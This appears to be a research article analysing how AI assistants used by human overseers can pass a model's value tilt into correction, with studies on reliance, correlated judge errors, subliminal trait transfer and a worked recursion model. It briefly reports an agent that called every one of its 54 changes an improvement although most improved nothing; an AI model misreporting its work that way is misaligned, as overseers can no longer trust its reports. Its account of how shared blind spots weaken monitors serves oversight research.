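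Schroeder and colleagues also used the labels to test GPT-4, the model that had made the suggestions. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the correct themes and adds few incorrect ones. The same GPT-4 answers averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen the model's suggestions.

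The same effect could hide most of the tilt in the end-of-life example. Suppose developers ask a panel of physicians for reference answers and give the panel an assistant that favours longer treatment in 60% of balanced cases. Unaided, the physicians would favour longer treatment in 50%. With a λ of 0.7, they would favour it in 57%. The model under review, at 60%, would then appear to have a tilt of 3 points instead of 10. Developers could conclude that they had almost finished correcting the model, when most of the apparent improvement came from the shift in the reference answers.

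### Checking a claim after seeing the answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether overseers protect themselves by checking the assistant's claims. It used questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, which most participants could not answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

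In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when asked directly. They made a guess, talked to the model and then revised their guess. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They distinguished somewhat between good and bad answers, since the odds they gave to the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. They ended with 71% accuracy, but would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

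Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the others did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. However, the planned tests showed no improvement in overall accuracy. The gain on wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence because the researchers had not committed to it in advance. The debate display in the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, had no clear effect.

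Still, two-sided arguments could plausibly reduce reliance on a single recommendation. In the ventilator case, an overseer would at least read an argument for comfort care. But the same tilted assistant might write both arguments and make one better than the other.

Participants in the second study had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. They read an answer from GPT-4 and searched the web, recording before and after the search how likely they thought each option was. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check, but these did not improve their accuracy.

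After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a group that could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe. They suggest participants may have grown more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims.

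A reviewer can make the same error with an end-of-life analysis. Confirming that the patient's kidneys have recovered and that about a third of similar patients leave hospital alive may make the recommendation of longer treatment seem better supported. But nobody disputed those facts, and checking them doesn't settle the difficult question of how much they should count against the patient's distress and his stated wish.

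Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the questions with web searches alone. They averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as the groups that had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied more. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study, while two did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern would fit if seeing the same GPT-4 answers raised weak researchers' scores and lowered those of strong ones.

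This second study also shows that an overseer can be influenced without a separate assistant, because the GPT-4 answer that participants read was the output they had to judge. Removing the assistant from a review removes one source of tilt, but the overseer still reads the case as the model under review presents it.

### When the bias outlasts the help

Developers might hope to recover an overseer's own judgement by switching the assistant off. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested how people judge after that happens. They asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue with cells in two colours. A majority of one colour meant disease, and a majority of the other meant health.

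Half the students saw recommendations from a simulated AI on 60 images. It was right on 50 of them and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of colours. Everyone then classified 25 more images unaided. Some of these had equal numbers of both colours, so the rule didn't determine an answer. The students received no feedback at any point.

| Images | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
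|---|---|---|
| 40/60 mix, during the help (errors) | 35% | 1% |
| 40/60 mix, after the help (errors) | 26% | 1% |
| Equal mix, after the help (classified in line with the AI's error) | 76% | 39% |

The students could do this task almost perfectly without help, yet many still followed the AI into obvious mistakes, and most of the effect then persisted. The result for the equal mixes is the most troubling for questions of value, because the AI had never given advice on one. The students seem to have learned a rule from the AI's errors and applied it where no answer was correct. Similarly, a doctor who has worked with an assistant that favours longer treatment might favour it too in balanced cases the assistant never advised on.

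The experiment was simplified. The students judged coloured squares, the unaided phase followed immediately, and nobody corrected them. The bias might fade after a week or after some feedback. Vicente and colleagues cite other experiments, including those of Glickman and Sharot, that found a similar carry-over. In their own experiment, students who had received the AI's accurate advice also made slightly fewer errors on the other images after the help ended.

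This carry-over makes λ harder to measure. If the same people judge first with the assistant and then without it, their unaided verdicts already contain part of its tilt. The difference between the two sets of verdicts will then be too small, which makes reliance look lower than it was. Researchers can avoid this by using separate groups or by collecting the unaided verdicts first.

Warning people about AI errors reduces the bias they take over from an AI, but only partly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments with a similar task. In the first, people acquired less bias when told that an AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias in AI also reduced the bias. The third added a group that worked without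 AI, and participants who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than that group.

A warning about errors may work less well against a tilt. It encourages people to look for wrong recommendations, which they could find in the tissue task by comparing the two colours. With a tilt, there may be no wrong recommendations to find, and searching without finding any could even increase an overseer's trust in the assistant.

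### Forecasters who kept their own view

There is evidence from outside the laboratory that people don't always absorb the views of AI systems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecast before November 2022 with its forecast after 1 February 2023. He then asked three language models to forecast the same questions.

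The crowd had moved in the models' direction, which at first looks like influence. But both may simply have been closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier forecast. Spiro separated the two explanations with a regression:

change in crowd forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier forecast).

β₁ measures the crowd's movement towards the actual outcome, and β₂ measures any additional movement towards the models, so β₂ estimates λ for the whole crowd. Spiro found clear movement towards the outcome (β₁ = 0.061) but no significant additional movement towards the models (β₂ = 0.023, 95% CI −0.027 to 0.073). He also found that the crowd's errors on different topics had not become more like the models' errors, though he compared only five topics.

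The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't show that there was no effect. But the upper end of the interval is well below the reliance found in the laboratory experiments, so large-scale copying is unlikely for this crowd at this time.

However, the later forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when many forecasters may not yet have used it. The models Spiro queried, including GPT-4o, were also newer than anything those forecasters could have consulted. The forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since the crowd was more accurate. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.084 on the full set of questions, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Spiro warns that less expert users might behave differently.

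Relying on an assistant can improve people's judgement without making everyone's judgement the same. *AI-augmented predictions* reports an experiment in which 991 participants answered six forecasting questions. Those who could consult an advanced language model were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, and there was no consistent evidence that this help made forecasts less diverse.

### Reliance where nobody has the answer

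The laboratory studies did not all report reliance in the same way, but the formula puts their results on one scale:

| Study | Measure | Without help | With help | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Errors where the AI was wrong, with reasoning and verdicts shown | 38.5% | about 55% | 0.27 |
| Vicente and colleagues | Errors on the images the AI got wrong | 1% | 35% | 0.34 |
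| Recchia and colleagues | Probability given to the model's answer, right or wrong | 53% | 81% | 0.60 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Suggested themes that the majority chose | 40% | 81–87% | 0.68–0.78 |

Differences in participants' knowledge and in the studies' methods could explain much of the range in the table, so it doesn't establish that people rely on AI more when a question has no single right answer. The first two rows cover only cases where the AI was wrong, and people had some chance of noticing the errors. The third row includes correct answers, which participants often had good reason to accept, and covers subjects they knew little about. The fourth is based on majority votes, which can exaggerate how much individuals changed their answers.

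A clearer difference is that factual questions give people more chances to discover that they relied too much on the assistant. A rater can compare a verdict with a quotation from an independent source, and a forecaster eventually learns what happened. Spiro could separate influence from learning only because every question had an outcome to include in the regression. In the ventilator case, the man may live or die after ten more days of treatment, but the overseer can't learn from either result whether continuing was the right choice for him.

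For the same reason, quoted evidence may not work as well in other settings as it did in the DeepMind experiments. Quotations from a medical record can be accurate and still be as selective as the summary in the ventilator case.

Developers can nevertheless measure reliance on questions of value without knowing the right answers. They could give overseers past end-of-life cases and randomly choose which overseers see the assistant recommend longer treatment and which see it recommend comfort care. If reliance is the same in both directions, λ is the difference between the shares of the two groups that choose longer treatment. If 65% of the first group and 35% of the second do, λ is 0.3. Multiplying λ by the assistant's tilt gives the number of points that overseers are likely to take over, but developers have to measure the tilt separately.

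## Why the assistant tends to share the tilt

How much of a tilt the overseer adopts also depends on how much of it the assistant has. Shared tilt, written ρ, is the fraction of the reviewed model's tilt that the assistant also has. If the model under review leans 10 points towards longer treatment and ρ is 0.6, the assistant leans 6 points, and an overseer with a λ of 0.5 adopts 3 of them. If ρ were 0, the overseer would adopt none of the tilt, however heavily they relied on the assistant.

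### How two models come to lean the same way

In the simplest case, the assistant is the same model as the one under review, as with OpenAI's code reviewer. The two then have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Their ρ will be close to 1 unless the instructions for the two roles change the lean.

Two models can also share a base model, which is produced by the long first stage of training on text, and differ only in their later training. Later training doesn't erase the base model's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom". Across ten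 leading reward models, the researchers found medium-sized differences between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models in how they scored words linked to different values. An assistant and the model it helps review may therefore share a bias that came from their common base rather than from raters.

Models built on different base models have still learned from much of the same text. Spiro suggests this is one reason different companies' models make similar forecasting errors. He also found that the models' biases across five topics correlated with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed (r = 0.87). On technology questions, the people overestimated the chance of a "yes" by an average of 25.0 points, and the models by 24.9. There were only 16 such questions, so the close match may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if the models had learned the bias from human writing.

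*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that training on mostly English text can skew models towards Western values. Switching to another company's model would probably not remove this kind of tilt, and some overseers would share it.

Similar preference training could have the same effect, since companies all reward answers that raters find helpful. The evidence for this is thin. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three open-weight models as judges after a short course of preference training. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 comparisons, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of months of commercial training.

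Two models can also make the same mistake because they read the same file. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a small pilot in which an AI agent made a series of changes whose real effect only a hidden user simulator could measure. The agent called all 54 changes improvements, although 56% improved nothing. A stricter AI judge read the full work, each change and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse. On a task where the text showed whether the work had succeeded, the judge did not make this mistake. Similarly, if the ventilator patient's file doesn't record his wish, the model and the assistant will both overlook it, whatever their training.

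### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. If that text includes tilted end-of-life advice, the new model can learn the tilt. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait even from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats" and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction, and then ask for its favourite animal. The student often answers "cat".

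Cloud and colleagues found this transfer when teacher and student had the same base model, but not when they had different ones. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in closely related ways, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights in roughly the direction that the trait had moved the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible account, in which the trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity that is partly specific to that model.

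Later experiments have weakened the claim that a shared base is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a student as having learned the preference if it gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
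|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer therefore occurs between unrelated models, but it is far weaker.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. They found it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all the weights, and only when the test prompt resembled the training prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the original prompt and in 12.9% without it.

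In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the first of these findings. They tuned the training speed separately for each size of add-on. With about 25,800 number lists, the smallest add-on produced a student that named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they adjusted all the weights. With far more data, adjusting all the weights also transferred the preference. Tang and colleagues likewise saw transfer without LoRA.

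Feng and colleagues also studied a variant that comes closer to the correction signal. A model with a biasing instruction writes nothing, and researchers use it only to choose which comparisons to keep from an existing set of human preferences, favouring those where the instruction makes the preferred answer look better. A student trained on the selected comparisons can acquire the bias. In these experiments, strengthening the usual penalty for moving far from the starting point increased the transfer, though one might expect it to limit the damage. With a weak penalty there was no transfer.

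An assistant that filters comparisons for the overseer might therefore pass on its tilt even if a person made every choice. However, most of these experiments used blatant preferences that researchers had planted, so they don't show that a 10-point lean in medical advice would transfer the same way.

### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so to measure similarity, researchers have to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) do this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

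Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each model gets 80 right. They are both right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12. On 9 of those 12, they choose the same wrong option.

1. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which they give the same answer, (72 + 9) / 100 = 0.81.
2. The chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. They would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions. They would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 0.013. The total is 0.653.
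3. CAPA is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible, (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45.

CAPA is 0 when the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and its maximum is 1. If the two models had chosen different wrong options on all 12 questions, CAPA would fall to 0.19. An older measure called error consistency would be 0.5 in both cases, because it records only whether each model was wrong.

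CAPA can also use the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. If one model gives two options 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their observed agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The CAPA values came from a separate multiple-choice version of the questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

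Part of the 0.84 correlation arises because more capable models both resemble the judges more and deserve higher scores. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all nine remained statistically significant. The remaining correlation plausibly arises because a judge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that if two sources are wrong equally often, a model will adopt more errors from the one whose errors resemble its own.

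Similarity also matters when one model is trained on another's labels. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the labels of smaller ones. The larger models improved most on tasks where they had been least similar to the smaller ones. A model under review improves less when it is trained on the labels of an assistant that makes the same mistakes.

Their most worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The researchers couldn't establish why the trend occurred, though harder questions explained little of it and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The results are correlations, and the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions.

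*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

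The pattern holds for newer models too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged pairs of answers with 91–93% accuracy, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight judges were much less accurate, but their errors correlated at only 0.20.

Difficult questions don't explain most of this overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 22 points less often than it would have been if the models' errors were independent, and item difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall.

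### What correlated errors cost

If n judges have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of their verdicts is as precise as the average of m independent judges, where

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes he knew. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. At that average, three judges are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3.

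A second check also helps less when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose two checkers look for a tilt in batches of a model's outputs, and each misses it in 20% of the tilted batches. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of those batches. In general, if each checker has a miss rate of p and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many.

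| Correlation between errors | What three judges are worth | Tilted batches that both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 independent judges | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% |

However, Spiro's 0.77 probably overstates how many blind spots the three models share. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which he scored as 0 or 1. Two forecasters who know nothing and put every event at close to 50% would both be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly because the questions are unpredictable.

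The average errors don't have this problem and are closer to what this article calls a tilt. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", Claude by 7.1 points, GPT-4o by 11.8 and Gemini by 14.0. If GPT-4o were the model under review and Claude the assistant, ρ would be 7.1 / 11.8, or 0.6. If Gemini were the assistant, it would have all of GPT-4o's tilt and more. Spiro detected no influence of these models on the human crowd, but the models would be poor checks on one another.

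### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference means a judge rates its own answers higher than their quality deserves. This bias would add to the problem if the assistant compared its own answer with another model's. But a judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or because the judge can't tell which answer is better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how often it still preferred its own answer to a better one. Then they replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge still preferred the bad answer, it couldn't be favouring itself. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, this failure to recognise bad answers, whoever wrote them, accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference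 on average, and about half of the findings lost statistical significance.

A smaller effect seems to survive stricter tests. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared how judges from four open-weight model families rated the same candidates. Each judge gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than the other judges did, although no judge rated its own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding names offers little protection. The strength of the effect varies between models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images and text, found relatively strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak self-preference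 in GPT-4o.

Familiarity may be part of the reason. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each word or word fragment in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to those in other families' text. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

In the ventilator case, the same model wrote both answers, so a general preference for its own writing would favour neither, but familiarity might still favour one. A model that usually recommends longer treatment is likely to give that recommendation a higher probability than its opposite, and an assistant with the same habit could rate the more predictable answer higher. None of these studies tested this explanation.

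### Shared errors and shared values

Most of the evidence so far concerns questions with known answers. Correlated errors on such questions don't prove that models share a tilt in values, or even a tilt on the questions themselves. For example, two models could misread the same 100 scans, both wrongly reporting disease in the same 50 and health in the other 50. Their errors would match perfectly, but neither model would lean towards either diagnosis.

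Two models can also share a tilt when their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the model under review and the assistant each recommend longer treatment in 60% of balanced cases, with each one's 60% chosen independently at random. The correlation would be zero, because calculating it subtracts each model's average error first, but the assistant would still have the model's full tilt. Developers who want to know ρ have to compare the two averages with the intended one.

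*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) comes closest to doing this. It put ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini for people in ten countries, and compared the 840 responses with World Values Survey answers from those countries. All three models leaned towards individualism. The lean was smaller in Gemini and almost the same size in Claude and GPT-5.4, which would put ρ near 1 between those two. But the lean reversed in Japan and in dilemmas about authority at work. Survey answers also describe what people value, which isn't necessarily what an adviser should recommend.

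*Agreement Overstates Evidence* adds a weaker hint. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.60. An "error" here is a disagreement with a reference label, and the labels are partly value judgements. The three models may share a view that the labellers didn't hold, or the labels may be wrong.

Agreement between models can also be harmless. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared how often ten leading models chose each of ten basic values across 3,000 dilemmas, and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 human participants, so most of what the models have in common here is also common to people. Even with a correlation this high, the models could still differ from people by a few points on a single value.

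Other leans appear in only some models. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that many open-weight models rated an action as morally worse when the sentence describing it contained grammatical errors. Human raters and the closed models in the study didn't do this. In Chandak and colleagues' clinical dilemmas, four of the 12 models gave patient autonomy far less weight than the physicians did, so ρ would depend heavily on which two models a developer paired.

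The evidence for shared factual errors is therefore strong, but the evidence for shared tilts in values is suggestive and comes from a few narrow studies. None of these studies measured ρ for end-of-life advice, and the result would depend on the right share of cases in which to recommend longer treatment, which medicine doesn't define. Suppose the model under review recommends longer treatment in 60% of cases and the assistant in 56%. If the right share is 50%, ρ is 6/10, or 0.6. If it is 45%, ρ is 11/15, or about 0.73, and if it is 55%, ρ is 1/5, or 0.2.

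## Where repeated correction ends up: a worked model

Reliance and shared tilt determine how much of a tilt gets through one round of correction. Developers run many rounds, so the tilt that remains depends on how those effects add up. The small calculation that follows illustrates this with invented numbers and is not a research finding.

### One round of correction

Let t be the tilt of the model under review, in percentage points. In the end-of-life example, t starts at 10. The overseers may have their own bias, h, which is how far from 50% they would land without help. The assistant's tilt has two parts. One is ρt, which it shares with the model under review and shrinks as that model improves. The other is b, a lean that stays constant as the model changes.

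The overseers review a large batch of balanced cases and decide what share should end in longer treatment. With a reliance of λ, their target is wrong by

s = (1 − λ)h + λ(ρt + b).

Developers then train the model to close a fraction k of the gap between its behaviour and that target:

new tilt = t + k(s − t).

A rule like this, which computes each round from the one before, is called a recursion. Suppose h and b are 0, λ is 0.6, ρ is 0.8 and k is 0.5. The model tilts 10 points towards longer treatment, so the assistant tilts 8. The overseers give its answers a weight of 0.6 and conclude that 54.8% of the cases should end in longer treatment. They therefore see an excess of 5.2 points instead of 10. Training removes half of that excess, or 2.6 points, so the model's tilt falls to 7.4.

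Correction stops changing the model once its tilt equals the error in the overseers' target. Setting t = s and solving for t gives the resting point:

t* = ((1 − λ)h + λb) / (1 − λρ).

Neither the starting tilt nor k appears in this formula, so they affect how long the loop takes to settle but not where. Each round multiplies the distance to the resting point by 1 − k(1 − λρ).

### Four loops from the same start

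All four loops below start with a tilt of 10 points, unbiased overseers (h = 0) and k = 0.5.

| Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant (λ = 0) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| λ = 0.6, ρ = 0.8, b = 0 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| λ = 0.6, ρ = 0.8, b = 3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| λ = 1, ρ = 1, b = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

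An assistant whose only flaw is that it has 80% of the model's tilt slows correction but doesn't stop it. Each improvement in the model also improves the assistant, so the next round has a slightly better target. With a constant lean of 3 points, the loop settles at 3.5. If overseers simply copy an assistant identical to the model, they never find anything to fix, and the model keeps its original tilt.

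The slow but successful loop depends on the assistant changing along with the model, as it would if developers built both from each new version. Suppose they instead keep using the original assistant, with its lean of 8 points, so that ρ is 0 and b is 8 in the recursion. The tilt still falls to 7.4 in the first round, as before, so developers couldn't tell from that result which loop they were in. It then falls to 6.1 in the second round and eventually levels off at 4.8.

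When the assistant shares the model's tilt, the effect of the assistant's own constant lean also grows. If that lean is 3 points, overseers with a λ of 0.6 adopt 1.8 of them. The loop settles at 1.8 points if the assistant shares none of the model's tilt, but at nearly twice that if ρ is 0.8, because the remaining tilt returns through the assistant in every round. The multiplier is 1/(1 − λρ), which is 4 when λρ is 0.75 and 10 when it is 0.9.

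The assistant looks better if the overseers are biased themselves, and there are reasons to expect that they are. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) points out that users may reward answers that support their own bias, or answers whose harm shows only later, and that this feedback may then enter training. Suppose the overseers lean 4 points towards longer treatment. The loop settles at 4 without help, at 3.1 with the assistant from the second row of the table, and at 1.6 with an assistant that has no tilt. As long as b is 0 and ρ is below 1, relying on the assistant improves the final result, although the loop takes longer to settle.

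### When correction makes the tilt grow

If h and b are 0, each round multiplies the tilt by 1 − k(1 − λρ), so the tilt grows only if λρ is greater than 1. Since λ can't exceed 1, this requires the assistant to have a larger tilt than the model it is helping to correct. With λ = 0.9, ρ = 1.2 and k = 0.5, the tilt grows by 4% a round and doubles in about 18 rounds. It can't grow past 50 points, where the model recommends longer treatment in every balanced case.

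A ρ above 1 is possible. In Spiro's forecasting data, Gemini's lean towards "yes" was about 1.2 times GPT-4o's. But if Gemini helped people correct GPT-4o, runaway growth would require a λ above 0.84, higher than any estimate from the laboratory experiments.

Milder growth only requires a model to start below its resting point, because the model then gets worse until it reaches that point. In the loop that settles at 3.5, the first round of correction raises a tilt of 1 point to 1.6, and later rounds raise it further. A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows a similar pattern. An initially unbiased model made decisions about two groups, each decision shifted the outcome the model was meant to predict, and the model was retrained on the shifted outcomes. Its error grew from zero and levelled off after about 10,000 steps, at about 0.2 for one group and −0.2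 for the other.

### Differences too small to notice

So far the overseers have noticed every discrepancy, however small. In practice, a gap of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance. If the gap must be at least twice its standard error, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,500 balanced cases, and detecting a half-point gap takes about 40,000. People can't read 40,000 long case analyses, but an assistant can process them, which is an advantage of using one.

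Let d be the smallest gap between the model's behaviour and their own target that overseers notice. If h and b are 0, the gap they see is (1 − λρ)t. They leave the model alone once this is no larger than d, so correction stalls when the tilt has fallen to

d / (1 − λρ).

A large training step can carry the tilt somewhat below this level, but small steps stop almost exactly there.

Suppose overseers without help notice gaps above 2 points, so correction stalls at 2. An assistant lowers d to 0.5:

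| λρ | What overseers see of a 2-point tilt | Where assisted correction stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.48 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

The assistant lets overseers notice gaps a quarter of the size they could notice before. It also moves their target towards the model's behaviour, which makes the tilt look smaller than it is. At a λρ of 0.75, the tilt looks a quarter of its true size, which cancels the benefit. Help therefore improves the final result when λρ is below 0.75 and worsens it when λρ is higher. More generally, help improves the result when λρ is less than 1 minus the ratio of the new detection threshold to the old one.

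This is why the same assistant can be valuable in one loop and harmful in another. At the highest reliance estimated from the experiments, 0.78, an assistant with 80% of the model's tilt gives a λρ of 0.62, and its help is worthwhile. If the assistant is a copy of the model, λρ is 0.78 and correction stalls slightly above 2 points, where it would have stalled without help. The overseers would have gone through far more cases to get there.

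A constant lean, b, makes the condition much stricter. Correction from above now stops at (d + λb)/(1 − λρ). For λ = 0.6, ρ = 0.8 and b = 3, that is 4.4 points, more than twice the unaided result, even though λρ is only 0.48. In this loop, the assistant improves on the unaided result only if b is below 0.9 points. Developers therefore need to know b as well as λρ, but a lean of 0.9 points is very hard to measure.

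### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

The mathematics of such loops is well known. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on past defaults, the model learns partly from the effects of the bank's own decisions.

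One of their examples has almost the same form as the recursion. A coin has a real bias μ, and the predicted bias θ pushes the outcome further in the predicted direction with strength ε. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and it settles at

μ / (1 − ε).

Here ε corresponds to λρ, and μ to the constant errors, (1 − λ)h + λb. If the real bias is 10 points and ε is 0.3, the bias settles at 14.3 points with repeated retraining.

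Perdomo and colleagues call such a point stable, because the model is already the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining would not change it. They distinguish this from the optimal model, which has the smallest prediction error once its influence on outcomes is counted. In the coin example, the optimal prediction is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 25 points, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin easier to predict. A loop that has stopped changing may therefore fall short of the best result, even when judged only by prediction error.

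At the stable point, the coin really does have a bias of 14.3 points, so the prediction is accurate. Oversight of end-of-life advice differs because the intended share is still 50%, and only the overseers' opinion of it has moved. A model that settles at a tilt of 3.5 points therefore matches what its overseers want but is still 3.5 points from the intended share.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining settles when the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically when ε < γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the training loss curves, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. For simple squared error the two are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, the counterpart of λρ < 1.

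If the conditions don't hold, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining flips between 0 and 1 forever. Overseers could cause similar swings if they responded to any excess of longer treatment by demanding comfort care everywhere. The recursion can't produce these swings, because its target moves gradually and training covers only part of the distance to it.

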